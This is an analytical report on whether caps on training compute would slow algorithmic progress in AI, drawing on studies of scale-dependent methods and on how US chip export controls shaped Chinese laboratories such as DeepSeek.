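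If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP (again excluding the negligible cases) and a cluster of 10⁶ TFLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. A cap at either level would exclude about half of that year's relevant innovations, and Barnett accepts that it might slow progress. Yet such a cap would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the leading models of 2025. A government could therefore set a limit that looks generous compared with past research but restricts much of the research done a few years later.

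The projection is imprecise. Over four years, the two ends of the confidence interval diverge by a factor of 11 for operations and 13 for hardware. None of the eight innovations from 2024 has a hardware figure, so the hardware trend relies on data that end in November 2023. The trends also describe only what researchers used. Projects that ran on larger clusters tended to use more operations, perhaps only because people run bigger experiments when they have more chips.

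### Compute used and compute required

Barnett's totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, because they omit failed experiments and early trials, which researchers rarely publish. In their note on contributions, Vaswani and colleagues mention that one of them tuned and evaluated "countless model variants", but their table of variations lists 18.

The totals also omit the earlier research that each innovation builds on and most later work to confirm a method or make it practical. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), for example, reports follow-up experiments that would take one GPU about four years to run. That is roughly ten times the GPU time of the experiments in the original Transformer paper, assuming each variant there took as long to train as the standard model, though the chips may have differed.

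The list of innovations has two further gaps. It omits the many methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep private, which may have needed more compute because these companies often work at the largest scale. Barnett also leaves out post-training. He notes that it generally used much less compute than pre-training, so experiments on it may also have needed less, but that growing spending on reinforcement learning could change this.

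On the other hand, researchers may have needed less compute than these totals. Under a cap, they could run smaller or shorter experiments and choose ideas that take less compute to test. Some savings would have been easy, because 13 of the 36 innovations are ways of doing the same mathematics faster or with less memory, and checking that the result is equally good doesn't require training a whole model. Researchers still used more than negligible compute on five of these 13, including 7 × 10²² FLOP on tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations within each layer of a network among several chips.

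The differences between universities and companies also suggest that researchers could have used less compute. Six of the seven academic innovations in Barnett's table took less than 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 12 of the 29 from industry. Academics may have used compute more efficiently, or they may have picked problems that needed less of it. Researchers under a cap might plausibly do either, but picking different problems would change what gets studied.

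Readers can use the appendix to check how much these opposite errors matter. Based on published operations, the cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have excluded 18 of the 36 innovations. It would have excluded 22 if every project had needed ten times as many operations, and 12 if every project could have managed with a tenth. Both counts still treat negligible operations as negligible. The result for operations therefore changes only moderately under fairly large errors, while the result for hardware is more sensitive, since the same changes would raise the number of exclusions from 10 of 23 to 17 or lower it to 4.

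Another limitation is that Barnett compares the cap with one project at a time, but a laboratory's compute has to cover all its projects, including those that fail. A laboratory with 10²¹ FLOP a month would have had enough compute for any one of the 18 permitted innovations, but perhaps not for the dozens of attempts from which a successful one emerged. His method can identify past projects that would have been too large for a cap, but not how many fewer projects researchers would start if everyone had less compute, which the estimates based on labour and compute are meant to measure.

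Based on his results, Barnett expects US export controls on chips to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably already have enough chips for experiments of this size. The 2024 data weaken this conclusion somewhat, because by then the typical project on his list took more than 10²³ FLOP. He also argues that governments that want to slow algorithmic progress will have to combine compute caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions on research.

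### Why a count of innovations is not a measure of progress

Barnett counts the Transformer the same as any minor improvement on the list. Two ideas appear twice. Multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens at once, has one entry for the original research and another for DeepSeek's version. The same is true of fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to supply a missing passage. All four entries are among the 18 that a cap of 10²¹ FLOP excludes, so counting each idea once would reduce the exclusions to 16 of 34.

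The innovations also differ greatly in value. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two of them could account for most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023, and *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts their share at 91% when extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025. The two are the change from an older network design to the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law, which showed that developers should train smaller models on more data than they had been. In Barnett's table, the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and Chinchilla 1.05 × 10²³, about 2,600 times as much. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed the first and excluded the second. How much that cap would have slowed progress depends largely on whether somebody could have found the Chinchilla result with a hundredth of the compute, which cannot be determined from a count of 36 innovations.

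Researchers may also fail to recognise the value of a method that a cap allows. Josephson points out that multi-query attention, a memory-saving form of attention, brought little benefit on the small models of 2019 and became important only on larger ones. Researchers who could never train a large model might have tried it and abandoned it.

Barnett selected methods that Meta and DeepSeek found useful for very large training runs, so methods that mainly help small models were unlikely to appear on his list. He thinks it plausible that strong caps would shift research towards innovations that take little compute to develop and are most useful for systems trained with less compute. A study of what large developers adopted cannot establish how many such innovations there are to find. For the innovations already on the list, he proposes estimating each one's compute-equivalent gain and comparing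 it with the compute used to develop the innovation. He also proposes interviewing researchers to learn how the compute used for the experiments in their papers compares with the total they used, including on failed experiments.

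## Training experiments on whether better algorithms need large scale

A cap on compute can remove most of the value of a method that researchers are still free to invent. This applies to scale-dependent improvements, whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the compute used. Suppose one method halves the compute needed to train any model, while another saves nothing on small models but cuts the compute needed for the largest ones to a fiftieth. A laboratory that can train very large models would work hardest on the second. Under a strict cap, the second would be useless and the first would keep its full value, so researchers would have a reason to switch to the first. Barnett's count of past innovations doesn't show how common each kind is, because it measures the compute researchers used to develop a method, not the size of model that benefits from it.

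To test whether better algorithms need large scale, two research groups trained small models with and without particular methods. Both concluded that the largest improvements depend on scale, but they tested only a few methods directly.

### Seven methods and two model sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compare each method with the one it replaced, at low and at high compute. They call a method compute-independent if its benefit is similar at both levels, and compute-dependent (which means the same as scale-dependent) if its benefit is small or negative at low compute and large at high compute.

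The researchers first used published results to sort seven well-known methods by whether their gains depend on scale. They judged four to be scale-dependent. The Transformer has the largest estimated gain, at 20 to 50. Mixture of experts, which activates only a few parts of the network for each word, has a gain of 7 to 11, and sparse attention, which relates each word to only some of the earlier ones, has a gain of 4.8 to 7. Multi-query attention brings no gain in training. The scale-independent methods have smaller gains. Rotary embeddings, which tell a model the order of the words, reach 1.7, and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep training stable, reaches 1.67. FlashAttention saves time rather than operations.

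Several of these classifications rest on judgement. The figure for the Transformer comes from comparing it with other translation systems of 2017, which gives little evidence of how its advantage changes with scale. Sanderson and colleagues class sparse attention as scale-dependent partly because developers need it most for very long texts, which take a lot of compute to process.

They then used nanoGPT, an open-source program for training small versions of GPT-2, to train models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. For each method, they counted how many steps the modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final error. A model that matched it in 25,000 steps would have a gain of 2. If the modified model never matched it, they counted how many steps the unmodified model needed to reach the modified model's best error.

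| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The paper's main result is a combined gain of 3.5 from scale-independent methods, but the same combination gave only 1.8 on the larger model. If that decline continued with size, these methods would help most on the small models that a strict compute cap still permits. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and the models were trained for only 50,000 steps, a twelfth of a full nanoGPT run.

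Multi-query and sparse attention made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about the same. Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as the start of a rise in benefit with scale, but they lacked the resources to train a model large enough to show a clear benefit. Their figures are also inconsistent. On the larger model, both methods reached a lower error than the unmodified model (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), so by the paper's own definition their gains should be at least 1. The difference is large for sparse attention, so the experiment may support that method's classification better than the reported gain of 0.96 suggests.

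A critic on an online forum objected that multi-query attention was the only scale-dependent method tested in the first version of the paper. It was also an odd choice because it is meant to save memory when a finished model runs. Its inventor had reported that training took about as long as before, while generating each piece of a word took 3.8 microseconds instead of 46. An experiment that records only training error would not show this benefit. Sanderson and colleagues have since added sparse attention to their experiments, but they still have not tested the Transformer or mixture of experts, which have the largest estimated gains.

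The critic also distinguishes finding a method from benefiting from it. Researchers first developed the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in runs of roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, which an H100 chip at half its peak speed could perform in under six hours. A small experiment can be enough if it lets researchers predict a gain at large scale, even if the gain doesn't appear in the experiment. OpenAI, for instance, predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Under a lasting cap, developers would have little immediate use for such a prediction, but they would know which methods to adopt if the cap ended.

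Josephson, a co-author of the paper, argues that experiments leading laboratories now call small may take dozens or hundreds of H100s. A cap on single runs would allow most experiments of that size, while a strict hardware cap would not.

### Removing improvements from a modern model

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran an ablation study on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

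Most components mattered little. The largest gain, 1.87, came from applying normalisation before each attention step instead of after it. A newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each training step) gave 1.67. Rotary embeddings gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the parameter adjustments during a run changed the result by less than 5%.

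The combined gain from the improvements was also smaller than the product of their separate gains. Researchers usually assume that gains multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold gain make a sixfold one. On that assumption, four of the components should have made the modern Transformer 3.55 times as efficient as an early one, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.33 times. When they included the change from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

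They explain the shortfall by suggesting that the parts of a design suit one another. The engine of a Model T might perform worse in a modern car than it did in the original, so testing it there would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. The combined gains come to 2.7 and 5.9 when Gundlach and colleagues compare individual training runs instead of curves fitted to many runs. With either method, adding up the published gains of improvements that need little computing power overstates what they would achieve together under a cap.

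They also considered improvements that their ablations had left out. Published estimates suggest gains by a factor of about 2 from mixture of experts, up to 3 from better training data and 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76. Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Known improvements, when measured on small models, therefore explain only a small part of that progress.

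### The widening gap between LSTMs and Transformers

Some of the missing progress could come from methods that help more on larger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million. An LSTM (long short-term memory) processes text one token at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier tokens. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips.

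Even a perfect model would make some errors, because nobody can always predict the next word of a text. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted this unavoidable error, which they put at 1.9, and found that the rest followed a simple curve in both designs:

remaining error = a × C^(−b)

C is training compute, and a and b are constants for each design. The exponent b was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so doubling compute cuts the Transformer's remaining error by about 6.2% and the LSTM's by about 4.5%. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's gain is the ratio of these two amounts. It grows as C^0.39, so it increases about 2.4 times with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

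According to the fitted curves, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a remaining error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute that developers typically used in 2017 gives a factor of 77.

By contrast, early and modern Transformers had almost the same exponent (0.089 and 0.093), and replacing an old optimiser with a new one also barely changed it. Most improvements made after 2017 therefore look roughly scale-independent in these tests, although Gundlach and colleagues did not run a separate scaling experiment for each one.

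The result depends on how well Gundlach and colleagues trained the LSTMs. They adjusted the learning rate for both designs and checked that one layer worked better than two, but they acknowledge that researchers have published very little on scaling LSTMs and that better settings could narrow the gap. They also left out the xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, because they wanted a baseline from before the Transformer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the xLSTM reaches a given training error with less compute than a Transformer, and that its advantages grow with the length of the text. The experiment by Gundlach and colleagues therefore measures what the field gained by replacing one particular LSTM, and doesn't show that every design in this family scales badly.

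### How much past progress depended on scale

The second scale-dependent change was the move to the Chinchilla scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier advised increasing the number of parameters as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Chinchilla showed that the two should grow at about the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it. They assumed that Chinchilla's formula for error is right and worked out how much compute developers would have wasted by following Kaplan. Their equation gives a gain of about 1.2 for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, 7 for 10²³ and 46 for 10²⁵, the EU's higher threshold. The mistake would therefore have little effect on a developer capped at 10²⁰ FLOP, but one training at 10²⁵ would waste most of its compute. The calculation also assumes that developers followed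 Kaplan's advice, which is unclear for many models.

With both changes in hand, Gundlach and colleagues estimated total progress at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total progress, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
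| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains in this table multiply. The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of about 1,300 times, and the logarithm of 1,300 is 88% of the logarithm of 3,360.

The estimate extrapolates the curves to training runs 65,000 times as large as the largest Transformer run in the experiments, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, holding the curves in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. This range includes the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured progress throughout it.

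Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but is reluctant to rely so heavily on one paper and such small experiments. The best-known designs have changed little, which supports the argument. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Their algorithms don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

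Better data is another possible explanation. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before its article even though training compute grew little. Better data would explain this more easily than methods that need ever larger training runs.

### Rival estimates and later tests

Patel and Han (2026) tested the role of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

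Multiplying those figures would give 44, but the newest recipe and the newest data together were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, an improvement of 1.57 times a year. This resembles the shortfall that Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han warn that their models were too small to benefit from many of the improvements. They think the main contribution of newer recipes was to make very large runs possible by keeping training stable and memory use under control, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure.

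They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research claiming that filtering helps at low compute but does harm at high enough compute. If so, a cap on compute would make work on data selection more valuable than it is today.

Another estimate comes from the cost of repeating an old result. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay whose writer has no experience training language models, a programmer can now match GPT-2 for $73, while OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. If cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6, as the essay estimates, software and data explain the remaining factor of 100, or about 1.9 per year. The writer's guess is that better data contributed a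 factor of 8, learning algorithms a factor of 5, and code that makes fuller use of the chips a factor of 2.5.

Tests of optimisers have given conflicting results on whether the gain from a better algorithm shrinks or grows with model size. Several groups have compared AdamW, the usual choice, with a newer method called Muon. Wen and Hall (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned ten optimisers and found that the best ones' speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon needs 48 to 52% of AdamW's compute at every size tested, with a slight improvement on larger models.

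A modified version may avoid the decline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) finds a 20 to 30% speedup at 1.2 billion parameters, and the speedup grows with longer training. But *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) finds that AdamW performs better than Muon after fine-tuning once the models have been pretrained on enough data. Larger models reach that point with less data per parameter.

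Tuning, the length of training and when researchers measure the result can all affect whether an optimiser counts as scale-dependent. If the gain from such optimisers does shrink with scale, they would be relatively more useful under a cap on computing power.

Mixture of experts may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2, but two studies cited by Forethought estimate gains of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both find that the gain grows with compute. The two estimates differ widely, but if the gain does grow, scale accounts for more than the estimated 88% of past progress.

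### How much progress a cap would leave

Forethought used an earlier version of the MIT results to compare actual progress with progress at constant compute. That version implied a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the remaining progress came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

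These estimates change the earlier example of a cap at 10²⁵ FLOP, which assumed that efficiency triples every year regardless of the size of the training run.

| Source of the yearly rate | Gain per year | Gain after four years | What a run at the cap then achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, for models of growing size | About 3 | 81 | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Forethought, at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9 | 13 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
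| Patel and Han, at a constant 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 | 6 | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

On the lower estimates, a cap becomes less effective far more slowly. However, both estimates come from runs much smaller than this cap would allow, by a factor of a million for Patel and Han and ten million for Forethought. Scale-dependent methods are worth more at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10¹⁸, so a developer at the cap could still gain a great deal from inventing a new one. The cap would prevent the developer from gaining still more by using the same method on ever larger runs. A lower cap would remove more of the value of such methods.

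Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from regulation, energy or chip supply, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Small developers may have benefited little from that progress so far. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient over roughly a decade. By comparison, hardware would have improved about 32-fold in ten years if operations per dollar had doubled every two years.

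Whether small developers fall behind also depends on how one measures success. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending grows exponentially. The gap between them eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as the share of test questions answered correctly, because both approach that maximum. It may persist or widen on a measure with no maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

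They assume that everyone gains equally from better algorithms. Their proof for measures with a maximum would still hold if the larger developer gained more, as long as the smaller one's effective compute kept growing exponentially. The gap might take much longer to close, though.

Sanderson and colleagues stress that some progress would continue under a cap on computing power. Layer normalisation and rotary embeddings work on models that almost any research group could train, so they would have been useful under any realistic cap. If hardware stopped improving, they expect researchers would concentrate on getting more out of each operation and on making scale-dependent methods work with less compute. Their experiments don't test this prediction. They add that laboratories with a lot of compute may also be the best at finding improvements that need little compute, because they can test more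 candidates. A hardware cap would shrink that advantage, but a cap on individual training runs would not.

Forethought argues that if the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, the case for capping training runs is stronger and the case for restricting research on them is weaker. Some proposals for an international cap would also ban research on better algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. If much of that fall came from larger runs, it would slow under the cap anyway, and the ban would be less necessary.

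Plan A takes the opposite approach, slowing progress in algorithms while training runs grow from about 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² in 2035. Forethought doubts that this would work, because larger runs make good methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale, which researchers could hardly overlook. At small scale, the same version might have looked no better than a well-tuned LSTM.

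Forethought also assumes that the pattern found in pre-training applies to later stages. It thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because a model must succeed at some tasks before training can reward its successes, and because small models improve far less. Many of the recent improvements in AI have come from reinforcement learning, but nobody has measured how its gains change with compute the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

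## US chip export controls and the work of Chinese laboratories

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the closest thing to a real test of how scarce compute affects AI research, because Chinese laboratories have worked under them for four years and have published much of what they did. The test is flawed because the rules kept changing, companies found ways around them, and there is no comparable group of Chinese laboratories with unlimited chips.

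### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first export controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rules covered only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made a chip with slower links, the H800, for Chinese customers. It computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

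In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped Nvidia from getting around the controls by selling China chips with slower links. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the rules of 17 October replaced link speed as a criterion with performance density, meaning how much computing a chip does for its size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which does arithmetic much more slowly. The H200, a standard Nvidia chip, is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

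In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The US government relented that summer, but the Chinese government then told companies in China to stop buying Nvidia chips, citing security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that 700,000 chips were left idle.

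US policy reversed again in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. BIS turned this into a rule in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity that US customers receive. By May, ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy the chip but held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

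Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. But CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Nvidia gave no reason.

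In the same week BIS extended the controls to rented compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already exceeded it have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so in December 2026 it was too early to see any effect.

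These reversals matter for research because a laboratory that expects the shortage to end has less reason to rebuild its methods around it. Even in the week of the new rule, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

### How much compute the controls removed

Nobody outside the companies knows precisely how much the controls have reduced Chinese laboratories' computing power. In the first year the reduction was very small, because the H800, which they could still buy, computes as fast as the H100. After October 2023 companies still had the H800s they had bought, and they could buy H20s, rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones.

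Renting computing power was a large loophole in the controls. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded in January 2025, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was one of the top customers of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served Chinese firms. These are one analyst's estimates, but the American government evidently thought the loophole important enough to close.

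Counts of hardware are imprecise. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about three quarters of the computing performance in its database to the United States and about 15% to China. But the database covers only 10 to 20% of China's AI computing performance, and Chinese owners had good reason not to disclose their machines, particularly those containing smuggled chips. The export controls also explain only part of the gap, since American companies would have spent more than Chinese ones anyway.

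By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for over 6 million yuan (about $900,000), according to one of CNA's unnamed sources. That is more than $110,000 a chip and about three times the price a year earlier. A Chinese laboratory paying this price faced a shortage. However, part of the rise must come from growing demand for AI, and part from Beijing's own limits on imports, which it imposed to reduce dependence on American technology and encourage the use of domestic processors.

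The shortage also affects some uses of compute more than others. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H200s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, enough for more than a hundred experiments of 10²³ FLOP, the scale that Barnett found typical of innovations published in 2024. A company with one such delivery can therefore test many ideas if it doesn't need the chips for its customers, but it cannot match the largest American training runs or serve hundreds of millions of users. For the biggest Chinese companies, the controls have probably limited final training runs and inference more than experiments. University groups and small firms, which cannot pay the unofficial prices, may be in a much worse position.

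### DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1

In December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, the model at the centre of this debate. The laboratory, which is owned by the founders of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours in total. Meta had reported 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. In DeepSeek's tests, DeepSeek-V3 outperformed every other open model, so it appeared to have matched or beaten Llama with about an eleventh of the chip time.

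The published figures show where the saving came from. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), gives the operations per token in the table. The last row is total operations divided by chip time.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) | Llama's figure divided by DeepSeek's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 2,448 billion | 250 billion | 9.8 |
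| Tokens of training text | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Total operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10.3 |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million | 11.6 |
| Operations per chip per second | 344 trillion | 386 trillion | 0.89 |

Almost all of the difference comes from doing fewer operations for each token. Getting more operations out of each chip contributed only about 12%.

DeepSeek needed fewer operations mainly because V3 is a mixture of experts. A router sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts (small sub-networks) in a layer, and one more expert processes every token, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token.

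The design accounts for only part of the factor of ten. V3 also benefited from several months' more progress, and Llama 3.1 405B was a compute-heavy model to compare it with. Qwen2.5-72B, a conventional model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses 394 billion operations per token, only 1.6 times as many as V3, though V3 is the stronger model. At equal performance, the gain is probably between 1.6 and ten, as are most published estimates for mixture of experts.

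Latent attention saves memory when the finished model is running, but does little to make training cheaper. As a language model writes, it stores some numbers about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. V3 compresses these numbers before storing them, so they take up 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the smaller total lets each chip serve more users at once. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that latent attention reduces this storage by up to 93.3%.

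DeepSeek also saved memory by training V3 at low precision. It did much of the arithmetic with 8 bits per number instead of the usual 16, which halves the memory the parameters occupy, from about 1,340 gigabytes to 670. In principle, the chip can also perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The last row of the table suggests that DeepSeek kept only a small part of this speed advantage over Meta, which trained Llama with 16 bits. The extra work of running a mixture of experts over slow links probably offset the rest.

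The export controls affect DeepSeek's design most directly through the links between chips. The model's experts are spread over many chips, so every token has to travel to the experts the router chooses and back. On an H800, this communication can take as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets the chips process one batch of text while exchanging data about another, and they limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They also saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, which splits each layer among several chips and therefore depends heavily on fast links.

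Press reports emphasized the training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Its report states that the sum covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The sum also excludes salaries, the purchase of the cluster, and the separate R1-series reasoning model whose answers DeepSeek used to improve V3. If the final run took up the same share of research and development compute as Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax and Z.ai, between 12 and 23%, DeepSeek would have spent roughly $25 million to $45 million on that compute in total. DeepSeek's figure can still be fairly compared with Meta's for Llama, which has the same gaps and would come to $62 million at the same rental price, but not with a rival's whole budget.

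### Sparse attention, 4-bit numbers and Chinese chips

Chinese laboratories continued in this direction after V3, and their own publications describe the methods.

Sparse attention, which skips most of the earlier tokens, saves the most computation in long texts. In *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), DeepSeek and its academic partners reported that, on texts of 64,000 tokens, their version ran nine times as fast as full attention in the forward pass and six times as fast in the backward pass, the two halves of a training step. DeepSeek then put a simpler version into its V3.2 model. A small component that needs little computation scores the earlier tokens, and the full attention calculation uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, which is under 2% of a 128,000-token text.

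Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, trained its Kimi K2 model on H800s in 2025. K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token, so it is a sparser mixture of experts than V3. Moonshot chose this ratio after small experiments in which sparser models reached the same error with fewer operations. For a later version, K2 Thinking, it adapted most of the parameters to 4-bit numbers during the last stage of training and reported that the model generated text about twice as fast. Most of the training computation still used longer numbers, so the saving comes when people use the model.

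Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. Three quarters of its layers replace ordinary attention with a calculation that needs less compute, and the amount needed grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Alibaba reported that the model matched or beat its earlier Qwen3-32B with less than a tenth of the compute. In January 2026 DeepSeek published a design called Engram, which moves some of the information a model stores into a large table that can sit in a server's ordinary memory. Such memory is cheap, and the chip controls don't limit it.

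Another line of work adapts models to Chinese hardware. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes a machine that links 384 of Huawei's Ascend processors so closely that they can share the experts of a DeepSeek model among them. This research uses a larger number of permitted chips in place of better, restricted ones, and there would probably have been little demand for it if Nvidia's chips had been freely on sale. Its connection to the controls is therefore clearer than that of any of the methods that save compute.

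### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency work

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats DeepSeek's use of the H800 as an adjustment to American policy and as evidence that China can innovate under constraint. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and claims that hardware constraints forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient approaches. This claim is plausible because the laboratories did what the theory of induced innovation predicts, and some of DeepSeek's engineering addresses the weakness that the 2022 rules created.

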